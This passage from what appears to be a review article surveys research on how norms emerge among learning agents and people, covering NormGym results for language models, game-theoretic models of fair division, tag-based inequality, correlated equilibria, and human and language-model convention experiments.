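The newcomer enters a simulated café to run an errand, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Scripted programs control the other agents. When anyone breaks the rule, a red cross visible to everyone marks the offender for one step. For 200 steps, a language model chooses the newcomer's actions and records its guesses about the rule. Its final guess carries over to new episodes, where the shortest route always breaks the rule. To succeed, the newcomer must finish the errand without ever breaking the rule.

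| Newcomer | Success in the café | Success in other places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human result for each rule | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Four smaller language models succeeded in at most 4% of episodes. The human figures cover 25 of the rules and use only the best performance on each, so they show that people can solve the tasks but not how well a typical person does. GPT-5.6 Sol did about twice as well when it knew the rule, which suggests that the main difficulty is working out the rule.

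The models learned mostly from their own punishments. Their guesses improved less after they saw others punished, and hardly at all after they saw others behave acceptably. In one episode, GPT-5.6 Sol guessed that agents must keep their distance from members of other groups. It saw 173 unpunished moves that broke this supposed rule, but changed its guess only after it was punished itself. Human participants, by contrast, reported relying mainly on watching others or on a mix of both kinds of evidence.

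Models also inferred rules that nobody enforced. Claude Opus 5 correctly described one queueing rule but also inferred a required exit route and several forbidden areas. In its final guesses, 43% of the separate rules had no basis in the real norm. Li and colleagues then trained a small model both to choose permitted actions and to judge other agents' actions. Its success on unfamiliar rules of the same family rose from 0% to 13.7%, but the main weakness remained, as it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

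The reinforcement learners failed in a different way. Without penalties for violations and collisions, they finished nearly all their errands in the café but usually broke the rule. With penalties, they waited on more than half of all steps, and in about a fifth of the episodes they only waited. Waiting let them avoid penalties without learning which actions the community allowed.

### Refusing a bad norm

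Some of NormGym's rules separate agents by shirt colour. One requires orange, green and blue agents to leave by different doors. Another allows only one colour group to occupy an area at a time. A newcomer that understood such a rule but refused to follow it would fail the test, just like one that had not understood it.

The rewards also give the newcomer no reason to refuse to follow a rule. Each of the errand's two goals earns 10 points and each violation loses 20, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand. Li and colleagues chose these numbers so that breaking the rule would never be worthwhile. That makes sense in a test of learning, but an agent that approves of a rule then behaves the same way as one that is merely avoiding punishment. The newcomer can only move or wait, so it cannot object to a rule or punish others, although Li and colleagues' definition of normative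 competence includes learning when to sanction.

None of these tests measures whether an agent will reject a norm that its group enforces. An experimenter could test this in Mao and colleagues' fruit world by adding a community that fines anyone who helps the short agent. The experimenter would raise the fine step by step and record the level at which the tall agent stops helping. A second community would fine agents for carrying fruit to an empty square, to check whether the tall agent resists all fines. The tall agent's reward would also have to exclude guilt, because otherwise its continued helping might reflect only the strength of that built-in motive.

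## Mathematical models of which norms learners reach

Each experiment so far used particular games, a particular learning algorithm and a limited number of runs. A population that learns to share apples on one map may do so because of the map, the algorithm or luck early in training. Mathematical models leave out the maps and pixels, so researchers can work out what happens in a whole family of games or from many thousands of starting points. They are much simpler than a neural network in Harvest, but they help explain which features of a learned norm are likely to recur elsewhere.

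### The folk theorem

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Repeating the game with no known last round can add many more. According to the folk theorem, if players care enough about the future and can see what the others have done, they can sustain almost any pattern of play as an equilibrium. The pattern must be possible under the rules and give each player more, on average, than the worst payoff the others could force on that player. With the payoffs used earlier (3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 4 for exploiting and 0 for being exploited), that worst payoff is 1, because a player can always defect.

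The pattern can be very unequal. Suppose agent A defects in every second round, while agent B always cooperates. A averages 3.5 per round and B averages 1.5. If either departs from the pattern, both defect for ever. B is most tempted in the rounds when A cooperates, since defecting would then earn it 4 instead of 3. It still does better by keeping to the pattern if

$$\frac{3}{1-\gamma^2} > 4 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

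The left side is B's return from earning 3 and 0 in alternate rounds, and the right side is its return from earning 4 once and 1 in every later round. The condition holds when the discount factor $\gamma$ is above about 0.77. At 0.99, a common setting in the experiments, B does best by letting A exploit it half the time.

Stronger punishments make harsher norms stable. Suppose each agent could also take 2 points from the other in any round without losing any itself. Both agents could then threaten to defect and fine each other forever, which would leave each with −1 per round. Under that threat, if $\gamma$ is above 0.5, B would do best to cooperate in every round with a partner that always defects, earning 0 each time, and neither agent would ever have to impose a fine.

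The theorem therefore does little to predict which norm a population will have, and a norm's stability is not evidence that it is fair. The theorem also leaves open whether learners would find a given equilibrium. The economist Ken Binmore built a theory of justice on the folk theorem, treating moral rules as a stable cultural system. Herbert Gintis objected in *Behavioral ethics meets natural justice* that the theorem's equilibria lack dynamic stability when a game has several players, so a population may not return to them after a small disturbance. Ordinary learners can also fail to sustain a strategy that the theorem permits, as Geng and colleagues found with tit-for-tat.

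### Dividing a cake

To find out which equilibrium a population reaches, a modeller needs a rule for how behaviour changes. The most widely used rule is the replicator dynamics, which biologists introduced as a model of reproduction. If a share $x_i$ of a large population uses strategy $i$, that share changes at the rate

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = x_i\left(U_i - \bar U\right),$$

where $U_i$ is the average payoff to strategy $i$ and $\bar U$ is the average payoff in the whole population. Strategies that earn more than average spread, and the rest shrink. The same equation can describe people imitating those who do well. In Skyrms, in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, notes, economists have also derived it as a limiting case of reinforcement learning. In that case, $x_i$ is the probability that a learner chooses action $i$.

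The philosopher Brian Skyrms used the equation to study fairness. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing what the other will demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, each player gets what it asked for. Otherwise neither gets anything. With three possible demands, a player earns:

| Player's demand | Partner demands 1/3 | Partner demands 1/2 | Partner demands 2/3 |
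|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 (modest) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 (fair) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 2/3 (greedy) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

Let $m$, $f$ and $g$ be the shares of modest, fair and greedy players. If players meet at random, their average payoffs are

$$U_m = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad U_f = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-g), \qquad U_g = \tfrac{2}{3}m.$$

Two states are stable. In one, everyone demands half. A modest newcomer would earn 1/3 and a greedy one nothing, while everyone else earns 1/2. In the other, half the population is modest and half is greedy. Both types average 1/3, and a fair newcomer would average only 1/4, because half its partners are greedy. A population that is one half modest, one third greedy and one sixth fair is also in balance, but any small disturbance can tip it towards one of the stable states.

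The outcome therefore depends on where the population starts. Skyrms shows that equal division always wins if more than 70% of players are fair at the start, since they then earn at least 0.7 × 1/2 = 0.35, more than either of the other types can. To estimate how often populations reach equal division from random starts, Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, ran a version with ten dimes 100,000 times:

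| Final demands | Share of runs | Average payoff in dimes |
|---|---|---|
| All demand 5 | 62.2% | 5 |
| Some demand 4, others 6 | 27.5% | 4 |
| Some demand 3, others 7 | 8.8% | 3 |
| Some demand 2, others 8 | 1.5% | 2 |
| Some demand 1, others 9 | 0.04% | 1 |

Between 57% and 63% of starting points led to equal division across coarser and finer versions of the game. A mixture lasts only if both types earn the same, and this condition determines the payoffs. In the second row, two thirds of players demand 4 and always get it, while the rest demand 6 and succeed two thirds of the time, so they gain nothing overall by demanding more. The mixture is bad for everyone because many pairs ask for too much and get nothing.

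### When like meets like

Skyrms then changed who meets whom. Suppose that players are somewhat more likely to meet others with the same strategy, so that a player of type $i$ meets its own kind with probability

$$p(i \mid i) = x_i + e(1-x_i),$$

where $e$ is 0 for random meetings and 1 if players meet only their own kind. At $e = 0.2$, every population that includes some fair players ends in equal division.

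A few fair newcomers in a population of modest and greedy players show why. Greedy players now meet one another more often, so the modest share has to rise to 5/8 before the two types earn the same 1/3. A fair newcomer meets another fair player one time in five, and otherwise meets a modest player five times in eight. It averages

$$\tfrac{1}{5}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{4}{5}\cdot\tfrac{5}{8}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2} = 0.35,$$

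which is more than 1/3, so fair players spread. The same calculation for other values of $e$ gives a fair newcomer $1/4 + e/2$, so they can spread once $e$ exceeds 1/6.

D'Arms, Batterman and Górny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, questioned the assumption behind this result. If players can influence whom they meet, only fair players have a reason to seek their own kind. Modest players earn the same with anyone, while greedy players earn nothing with one another and so have every reason to avoid one another. The paper simulated a finite population in which each type could have its own tendency to seek or avoid its own kind. When only the fair players sought one another, some starting points again led to the mixture of modest and greedy players. The set of such starting points grew by about 67% when greedy players also avoided one another, and by another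 13% when being choosy about partners reduced a player's payoff.

Applying their formulas to a few fair newcomers gives the following averages:

| Tendency (strength 0.2) | Fair newcomer's average | Average in the mixture | Can fair players spread? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random meetings | 0.25 | 0.33 | No |
| All types seek their own kind | 0.35 | 0.33 | Yes |
| Only fair players seek their own kind | 0.30 | 0.33 | No |
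| Fair players seek their own kind, greedy players avoid theirs | 0.25 | 0.33 | No |

Skyrms's result thus depends on greedy players being made to play each other against their interests. D'Arms and colleagues accept that this could happen if people learn their strategies from parents or neighbours and then deal mainly with those same people, but they see no reason to expect it among players who choose their own strategies. They also doubt that the game represents much of ordinary life, where there is no referee to confiscate the cake. The game fits better if the cake stands for something that spoils while people argue, but people in such disputes usually know one another and can choose their partners, which again makes random meetings unrealistic.

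In reply, Skyrms proved that the model with correlated meetings is structurally stable, meaning that sufficiently small changes to its equations don't change its overall behavior. Several of the results also hold under many other rules for how successful strategies spread. This answers the worry that fair division depends on the exact form of the replicator equation, but the proof doesn't cover large changes, such as letting greedy players avoid one another. Skyrms accepts that plausible large changes matter too, and had claimed only "perhaps, the beginning of an explanation" of our concept of justice. Ernst (2005), in *Robustness and Conceptual Analysis in Evolutionary Game Theory*, addresses the related objection that such games are too arbitrary and oversimplified.

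### Neighbours and ways out

Alexander and Skyrms found that correlation can arise without anyone choosing partners. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid, where each divided ten dimes with its eight neighbours and then copied the most successful of them. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about sixteen generations on average.

Equal division spreads because fair players earn more at the border with a mixed group of players who demand 4 or 6, and players there copy the fair side. A fair player just behind the border has eight fair neighbours and earns 40. A player on the other side who demands 6 gets nothing from its three fair neighbours, so it earns only 30 even if its other five neighbours all demand 4. When the researchers gave players new random neighbours in every generation, equal division won in only 68% to 70% of runs, so the fixed neighbourhoods were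 responsible for its greater success. In *Modeling Morality*, Veit describes Alexander's later book on such models as partly an extended test of how robust Skyrms's results are.

Many of the learning experiments are closer to the random version. McKee and colleagues, for example, drew five agents at a time from a population of 30, so an agent had no lasting neighbours. Harvest is also far more complicated than a choice among a few demands.

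Occasional mistakes can also lead a population to equal division. Peyton Young proved that if players sometimes choose at random, the share of time the population spends at equal division approaches 100% as these random choices become rarer. However, reaching equal division can take so long that a simulation ends well before it happens. Alexander and Skyrms calculate that a population of 10,000 stuck with demands of 4 and 6 would escape only if 1,334 of the players demanding 6 tried demanding 5 at the same moment.

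What players can do instead of bargaining also affects which norm they reach. Wagner (2012), in *Evolving to Divide the Fruits of Cooperation*, combined the cake game with the stag hunt. Two players who hunt a stag together must then divide it, while a player who hunts hare alone has nothing to divide. Suppose the stag is worth 6, and a modest player gets 2 from it while a fair one gets 3. If a hare is worth 2.5, nobody has a reason to join a hunt for a modest share, so greedy players run out of partners and the unequal division collapses. If a hare is worth less than 2, unequal division can last, but fewer starting points lead to it than in the cake game alone. The option to hunt hare thus protects players from bad bargains, but it can also prevent cooperation altogether.

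### Learners with different motives

The cake game can also be used to test whether a dislike of inequality could evolve, a question Hughes and colleagues left open. In the 2026 paper *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell paired learners for 50 rounds of dividing 10 units, with demands of 2.5, 5 or 7.5. Each learner tracked its partner's past demands and chose the demand that would earn it the most against them. Two selfish learners settled on equal shares in about 82% of runs.

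Other learners disliked inequality. They valued an outcome at

$$u_i = \pi_i - \alpha\,\lvert \pi_i - \pi_j\rvert,$$

where $\pi_i$ and $\pi_j$ are the amounts that the two players receive. With $\alpha = 0.25$, accepting 2.5 while the partner takes 7.5 is worth only 2.5 − 0.25 × 5 = 1.25. These learners were therefore slower to give in to a greedy partner. Their average totals over 50 rounds, out of 250 for equal sharing throughout, were:

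| Learner | With a selfish partner | With an inequality-averse partner |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 228 | 223 |
| Inequality-averse | 236 | 234 |

Inequality-averse learners earned more than selfish ones with either kind of partner, so they would take over any population in which higher earners leave more successors. Part of their advantage came from unequal splits. When a mixed pair failed to share equally, the inequality-averse learner usually got the larger share because its selfish partner had given in first. Pairs of inequality-averse learners did well because they agreed on equal shares sooner and wasted less.

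This is better evidence that a social motive can arise without designers tuning its strength to get good results. But Torsell still supplied both of the motives that competed under selection, and the advantage nearly disappeared with demands of 4, 5 and 6.

The learning rule can matter as much as the motive. Golman and Page (2009), in *Basins of Attraction*, compared the replicator dynamics with best-response learning, in which players switch to whatever earns most against the current population. In symmetric games with two strategies, the same starting points lead to the same equilibria under both rules. But they constructed games with three strategies in which the two rules lead to different equilibria from almost every starting point. Those games are special cases, but they show that a norm found with one algorithm may not appear with another. The 62% figure also depends on treating every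 starting mixture of demands as equally likely, and newly initialised neural networks may not be spread so evenly.

### Labels that mean nothing

The players in these models all look alike, but in a 1999 model Robert Axtell, Joshua Epstein and Peyton Young gave each agent a visible tag, such as a colour, that did not affect what the agent could do or earn. Agents remembered what partners of each colour had recently demanded, and usually made the demand that would have earned them the most against those past demands.

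Economic classes could then emerge by accident. Suppose several blue agents happen to demand a large share from red ones. Red agents remember this and start to ask blue agents for less. Blue agents find that red agents accept small shares, so they keep asking for more. Within each colour, agents may still divide everything equally. No agent has to prefer its own colour or believe that the other deserves less.

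With Skyrms's three demands, blue agents get 2/3 from each meeting with a red agent, and red agents get 1/3. A red agent that demanded half would get nothing, and a blue agent that did so would lose 1/6, so neither has a reason to change. The average payoff is 1/2, the same as under equal division, so total reward would not reveal any problem. Without labels, unequal demands waste much of the cake because greedy players cannot tell whom to avoid. Colours let agents predict who will give way, which removes the waste and makes the inequality permanent.

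Agents' tendency to meet others of their own colour does not help here, because it makes meetings between blue and red agents rarer without changing what happens in them. Random mistakes may eventually restore equality, but this can take an extremely long time. *Mesoscopic Effects in an Agent-Based Bargaining Model in Regular Lattices* notes that real societies also have lasting norms that give people different shares according to their group.

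Which colour wins in this model is a matter of chance, but the philosophers Cailin O'Connor and Justin Bruner have studied cases in which one group starts with an advantage. The first such advantage is being in the majority. If 10% of agents are red, the rest are blue, and all mix at random, 90% of a red agent's partners are blue, but only 10% of a blue agent's partners are red. Red agents therefore learn how to deal with blue agents much faster than blue agents learn how to deal with them.

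Learning faster can be a disadvantage. Suppose the possible demands are 4, 5 and 6 dimes, and everyone at first chooses at random. Demanding 4 always succeeds, demanding 5 succeeds two thirds of the time and demanding 6 succeeds one third of the time, so the average earnings are 4, 3.33 and 2 dimes. Red agents, the faster learners, soon learn to demand 4. By the time blue agents have learned much about red ones, most red agents demand 4, so demanding 6 earns blue agents the most. Biologists call a similar advantage for the slower side the Red King effect. The effect can reverse with other demands. If they are 2, 5 and 8, the initial averages are 2, 3.33 and 2.67, so the faster learners move away from the low demand.

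A difference in power works in a similar way. Suppose that a strong agent keeps 3 dimes if bargaining fails, while a weak one gets nothing. Against partners that choose at random, their average payoffs are:

| Demand | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 3.33 | 4.33 |
| 6 | 2 | 4 |

The weak agent does best by asking for 4, while the strong agent loses little by asking for more. Once weak agents have learned to ask for 4, strong ones learn to ask for 6. Equal division remains an equilibrium, but learners become less likely to reach it. A good alternative protected fairness in Wagner's model because everyone had one, whereas here only the strong side has one and gains at the weak side's expense.

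### Norms as shared signals

Two agents can use a coloured tag to determine which of them should give way, much as drivers use a traffic light. *The emergence of division of labour through decentralized social sanctioning*, the published version of the study by Yaman and colleagues, distinguishes norms that change the payoffs through sanctions from norms that provide public knowledge agents can use to choose among existing equilibria. Gintis, in *Social norms as choreography*, argues that a norm works like a choreographer who suggests an action to each player.

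Game theorists describe such arrangements as correlated equilibria. Each player sees a signal that suggests an action, and different players' signals can be related. The arrangement is an equilibrium if each player does best by following its own signal when the others follow theirs. Bryce Morsky and Erol Akçay showed in 2019 how such norms could evolve, and Puelma Touzel reworked their theory in the notation of reinforcement learning. In the theory, a norm prescribes what the player should do after each signal and describes what the other player will do.

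Puelma Touzel's main example is chicken, with two cars at an intersection. Let $B$ be the reward to each car if both stop, and let $L$ be the extra reward for going when the other stops. With $B = 3$ and $L = 1$, the payoffs are those given for chicken at the start. A car that stops earns 3 if the other stops and 1 if the other goes, while a car that goes earns 4 if the other stops and 0 if the other also goes.

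Without signals, each driver in the symmetric equilibrium goes at random half the time. Each then averages (3 + 1 + 4 + 0)/4 = 2, and they crash in a quarter of their meetings.

Now suppose that a light shows each driver "stop" or "go" and never shows "go" to both. It shows "stop" to both with probability $b$, and otherwise gives one of them "go", each equally often. A driver that sees "go" knows that the other will stop, so it earns 4 by going and 3 by stopping, and it obeys. A driver that sees "stop" cannot tell what the other sees. The probability that the other has also seen "stop" is

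$$q = \frac{b}{b + (1-b)/2} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

Stopping earns $3q + 1(1-q) = 1 + 2q$ on average, and going earns $4q$. Stopping is at least as good if $q \le 1/2$, which means

$$b \le \frac{1}{1+2L} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

Drivers therefore have a reason to obey only if the light shows "stop" to both of them at most a third of the time. At a third, each averages (3 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2.67, and nobody crashes. Both would earn 3 if both always stopped, but then each would know the road was clear and would go. The norm works because a driver who disobeys a "stop" signal risks meeting someone with a "go" signal. The one-third limit falls as the temptation $L$ grows.

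The payoffs alone give drivers a reason to obey, so no police officer is needed. The theory therefore covers some patterns that would not count as social norms under the sanction-based definition used for Vinitsky and colleagues' experiments.

A norm that is worse than the best one can still last. Suppose $b$ is 1/5. If all drivers follow the light, each earns 2.6 on average. If they all do the opposite, going on "stop" and stopping on "go", each earns 2.0, because they crash whenever both see "stop". But a lone driver who began to obey the light among them would earn only 1.4. Puelma Touzel ran the replicator dynamics on such norms and found that, as $b$ fell, a larger share of starting points led to the opposite norm.

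The signal can also be unfair. Suppose the light always shows "go" to blue cars and "stop" to red ones. A red driver earns 1 by stopping and would crash and earn 0 by going, so it does best to obey. Blue drivers earn 4. The average across both colours is 2.5, the same as with a light that alternates between them. Both lights satisfy the same conditions for an equilibrium, although the alternating one shares the waiting equally over time and the biased one makes red drivers wait every time.

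Learning agents can coordinate in this way without a traffic light by responding to a partner's colour or position. Puelma Touzel suggests that they could also use what they saw others do in the previous round. The theory assumes that actions never change the state of the world, but in Harvest, what one agent eats reduces what can grow later.

### Structure, history and power

Different features of a norm have different sources in these models, and an experimenter can test for each by changing one thing at a time:

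| Feature of the norm | Main source in the models | Test in a simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents avoid crashes and wasted bargains | The payoffs | Change how much agents lose when they fail to agree |
| Shares are equal | Equal positions and who meets whom | Change the matching or give some agents a better alternative |
| One colour or signal prevails over another | History | Start again from new random policies |
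| One group gets more | History, group size or power | Swap the labels, then the group sizes and powers |
| The norm is very harsh | The strength of punishment | Limit what agents can do to one another |

A game's payoff structure does not by itself determine which norm learners reach. The payoffs in the game of chicken make some way of taking turns valuable, but they are compatible with obeying a fair traffic light, obeying one that always favours blue cars, or doing the opposite of what the light shows. *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, which models populations with incompatible preferences, likewise describes a tendency for norms to form "whatever their content may be".

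Equal division is the strongest candidate for a norm that learners would reach in many worlds. In the cake game, they reach it from most starting points, and from nearly all of them when agents bargain with neighbours. Alexander and Skyrms argue that it is also the just result there, because neither player has a special need or claim, and players in equal positions should get equal shares. A defender of natural law could cite this as a case of learners finding a correct principle by trial and error.

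The labelled models weaken that argument. A colour that affects nothing gives an agent no claim to a larger share, so by Alexander and Skyrms's principle the just division is still equal. Yet with colour labels, the same kind of learning can lead to a lasting division of 2/3 and 1/3. Learners respond to any difference that helps them predict one another, whether or not it matters morally. Equal sharing among identical agents in a simulation is therefore weak evidence that they would share equally with an agent that looked different, belonged to a small minority or had less to fall back on.

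## Comparisons with people and with language-model agents

The learners described so far start as random networks or simple equations. If people in the same games arrive at similar norms, the simulations are more likely to reflect something general about social learning than a quirk of one algorithm. Language models offer a second comparison, because they can talk to one another and copy one another's work. But both people and language models have learned a great deal of human morality before the experiments begin.

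### Cleanup with human players

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (2021), McKee, Hughes and colleagues had 120 people play Cleanup in groups of five and paid them half a penny per point. Each group played seven two-minute episodes under each of two conditions. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each had recently cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked alike, and each player saw only their own bar.

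The researchers also trained 120 agents for each condition. Self-interested agents usually fail to cooperate in Cleanup, so these agents had an added reward that represents a concern for reputation:

$$r^{\text{rep}} = -\alpha\max(\bar c - c_{\text{self}},\,0) - \beta\max(c_{\text{self}} - \bar c,\,0)$$

Here $c_{\text{self}}$ is a running total of the agent's own cleaning that decays over time, and $\bar c$ is the group's average. $\alpha$ averaged about 2.71 and $\beta$ about 0.18. An agent one unit below the group's average therefore loses about 2.71 in reward at that step, nearly the reward for three apples, while an agent one unit above it loses only about 0.18. In the anonymous condition, agents received information only about cleaning by others within nine cells.

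| Measure | People, anonymous | People, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | Agents, identifiable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group reward | 982 | 1,227 | 339 | 604 |
| Steps spent cleaning | 337 | 396 | 299 | 422 |
| Turn-taking | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Territoriality | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

Turn-taking is 0 if one member makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Territoriality is 1 if members keep to entirely separate parts of the river. All four measures moved in the same direction for people and agents. Groups that took turns more also earned more, and in a statistical analysis turn-taking accounted for about 29% of the extra reward among people and 47% among agents. But the researchers did not control turn-taking directly, so this link may partly reflect something else that helped these groups.

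Being identifiable had much larger effects on agents than on people. It raised group reward by 78% among agents and 25% among people, and people's turn-taking rose only slightly. Because people react more slowly than agents, McKee and colleagues made apples grow faster in the human version of the game and let the river hold more waste before growth stopped. The direction of the effects is therefore more comparable than their size. People also played both conditions in a single session, while each agent trained on 100 million steps of experience in one condition. The agents had to learn their social habits, while the people were mostly applying ones they already had.

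The effect of anonymity on the agents follows almost directly from their reward, because a motive to match others' cleaning has little effect when agents cannot see how much others clean. Turn-taking is more informative because the reward formula has no term for it, although the formula does encourage it. An agent that has been eating for a while falls below the group's average for cleaning and has a reason to clean, while one that has just cleaned a lot can leave for the orchard without a penalty.

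In a later account of the same experiment, *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025) suggest that turn-taking emerged, rather than a division of the river into territories, because it is easier to learn. When a cleaner returns to the orchard, apples soon become scarce unless another agent replaces it, so agents can learn to treat its return as a signal to go and clean. Five agents wandering at random will almost never stay in five separate territories long enough to discover that this works. People may miss the territorial solution because video games have taught them to explore the whole map. If this is right, the same norm can appear in very different learners because it is easy to find, whether or not it is the best one.

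Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that their agents start with common knowledge of a norm that everyone should clean. The bars gave the human players a similar hint. The experiment is therefore about how groups maintain a standard of good conduct they have been given, rather than how they discover one.

The 2025 paper also describes a 2019 experiment by Wang and colleagues on where social motives might come from. They used simulated evolution to adjust the strength of agents' added rewards in Cleanup. Altruistic motives did not evolve when selection depended only on each agent's own reward, but they could evolve when the success of group members was tied together. This result is less encouraging than the one from the cake game, where learners that disliked inequality earned more than selfish ones.

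### How people learn norms

Psychologists disagree about whether people learn norms by the same general processes they use to learn everything else. In 2006, Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich proposed that people genetically inherit mental mechanisms specialised for norms. One mechanism learns the rules from the local culture. Another stores them and produces a motive to obey them and to punish those who don't.

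Supporters of this nativist view point to how early normative behaviour appears. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from how an adult did it, and six-year-olds will give something up to punish an unfair division between two other people. Adults also cooperate in experimental games with anonymous partners they will never meet again, which suggests they value following the norm for its own sake.

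Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, objects that Sripada and Stich define norms as rules without explaining what a rule is when nobody has written or spoken it. Heyes starts instead from three kinds of behaviour: complying, enforcing and commenting. Heyes attributes much of this behaviour to general learning processes that people share with many other animals. People also reason explicitly about norms, using what Heyes calls a "cognitive gadget", a skill that children build through contact with others and that cultures pass on and refine.

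A nativist can reply that very young children have had little time to build such a gadget and that general learning does not obviously explain why people obey norms when they expect nothing in return. Heyes presents the theory as a framework for future tests and complains that the two camps rarely test their ideas against each other.

The dispute affects which simulated agents best model people. If Heyes is right, ordinary reinforcement learners may be a fair model of how people come to comply with norms and enforce them, but not of how people come to criticise, explain or justify behaviour, which no agent in Harvest can do. If the nativists are right, people are more like the agents that Vinitsky and colleagues built, which had an added reward for punishing as the group does. On both accounts, people take most of the content of their norms from those around them, which gives little support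 to the idea that an individual works out moral rules alone by trial and error.

Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on how adults learn which punishments are customary. In *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, they showed 314 adults in Quebec short descriptions of people breaking norms, such as someone swearing at their children's daycare. For each description, participants chose whether to do nothing, gossip about the offender, avoid the offender in future or make a derogatory remark. At first they chose to do nothing in 73% of cases.

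Participants then read 22 new descriptions and guessed how a previous participant had reacted to each. After each guess they saw a real answer, but the researchers had selected the answers so that 15 of the 22 favoured one type of punishment. When participants judged the original cases again, they chose that punishment more often than before. These cases involved different offences from the ones they had seen others punish, so participants had not simply copied reactions to particular offences.

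This resembles how Vinitsky and colleagues' agents learned from a public record of sanctions, except that nobody rewarded the participants for agreeing. The language models in NormGym, by contrast, learned little from watching others. But 93% of the participants were women, they answered questions about imaginary cases, and the study did not follow them afterwards. They moved towards gossip, avoidance or confrontation depending on what they happened to see, so people can pick up a general custom quickly without finding out whether it is a good one.

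### Naming conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether language models would settle on a shared convention. In most of their experiments, 24 copies of one model played in random pairs, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if their letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. If they chose at random, they would match one time in ten and each lose an average of 35 points per round.

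Each agent could see the results of its last five meetings. Its instructions were to maximise its own points and didn't mention the larger population. Even so, each population settled on a single letter. Three of the four models tested did so within about 15 rounds, and agreement also emerged in populations of 200. The models' weights never changed, so the agents adapted only by reading their recent history.

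Some of the ten letters were more likely to win than others. Ashery and colleagues traced this bias in a simpler game with two letters, Q and M. At first, agents running Meta's Llama 3.1 chose each about half the time. They nearly always repeated their choice after a success and switched after a failure. But after two failures in a row, they switched to M 84.8% of the time if their last partner had played M, and to Q only 45.1% of the time if the partner had played Q. Differences like this build up over many meetings, and populations tended to end on M.

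Nothing in the payoffs favours M. It wins in run after run because the agents all share a model that is biased towards it, but an experimenter might think they had discovered something special about the letter. Recurrence across runs is therefore weak evidence of discovery when every agent is a copy of the same model. The evidence would be stronger if different models, trained on different material, reached the same result.

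Ashery and colleagues then tested how easily a committed minority could overturn an established convention. They added agents that always used the other letter. This letter was no better than the one it replaced, so the minorities that succeeded did so through persistence. The minority needed ranged from 2% of the population (one agent among 48) to 67%, depending on the model and the letter being promoted. A human experiment with a similar design found a threshold of about 25%.

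### Hunter-gatherers with assigned characters

A letter has no moral content, but other researchers have simulated the evolution of morality itself. Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution*, placed eight language-model agents in a text-based world of hunter-gatherers. Agents could gather plants, hunt, share food, talk, rob, fight and have children. The researchers gave each agent one of four characters:

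1. **Universal:** helps everyone and harms no one.
2. **Reciprocal:** helps those who help others in return.
3. **Kin-focused:** helps only relatives.
4. **Selfish:** helps nobody, including its own children.

Children inherited their parent's character, and no agent could change its character. A character survived a run if at least one agent had it after 80 time steps.

| Setting | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
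|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful food | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to talk | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Characters hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that selection favours cooperation and that universal and reciprocal morality survive most stably. The universal character survived in at least half the runs in every setting, but the evidence for the reciprocal character is weaker. When food was plentiful, it survived no more often than the selfish character, and kin-focused agents did best. The other settings had only four runs, so a lead of three to two is a difference of one run.

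The world also favoured cooperation from the start. According to the agents' instructions, killing an animal in one round usually takes about four hunters, and an animal provides far more food than plants do. Selfish agents were further handicapped because children were born weak and usually needed food from a parent, which selfish parents by definition did not give.

Some results were harder to predict from the design. When food was scarce, selfish agents sometimes attacked one another because they recognised each other as rivals. When agents' characters were hidden, reciprocal agents sometimes mistook allies for enemies, while universal agents avoided this mistake because they helped everyone. These are plausible reasons why a generous policy might last, and researchers could test them in populations that learn from reward.

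The agents did not learn their morality, however. Their instructions described universal agents as "fair, compassionate, respectful, brave, trustworthy, and wise", and selfish ones as willing to "lie, steal, manipulate, or fight". Agents recorded their memories in a form that covered whether a successful hunter had shared fairly, whether the hunter was a free rider and how to retaliate. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that individual agents follow their assigned characters, and treat only the survival of each character as an emergent result. The simulation is therefore evidence about which assigned moralities do well in this world, but it does not show how agents might acquire one.

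### What the models have already read

Even a language model with no assigned character has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, including religious texts, moral philosophy, advice columns and explanations of the prisoner's dilemma. If it shares food fairly, it may be reproducing something from that writing. Developers usually train the model further to give answers that people approve of. Fair behaviour in a language model is therefore weak evidence that interaction alone leads agents to fairness.

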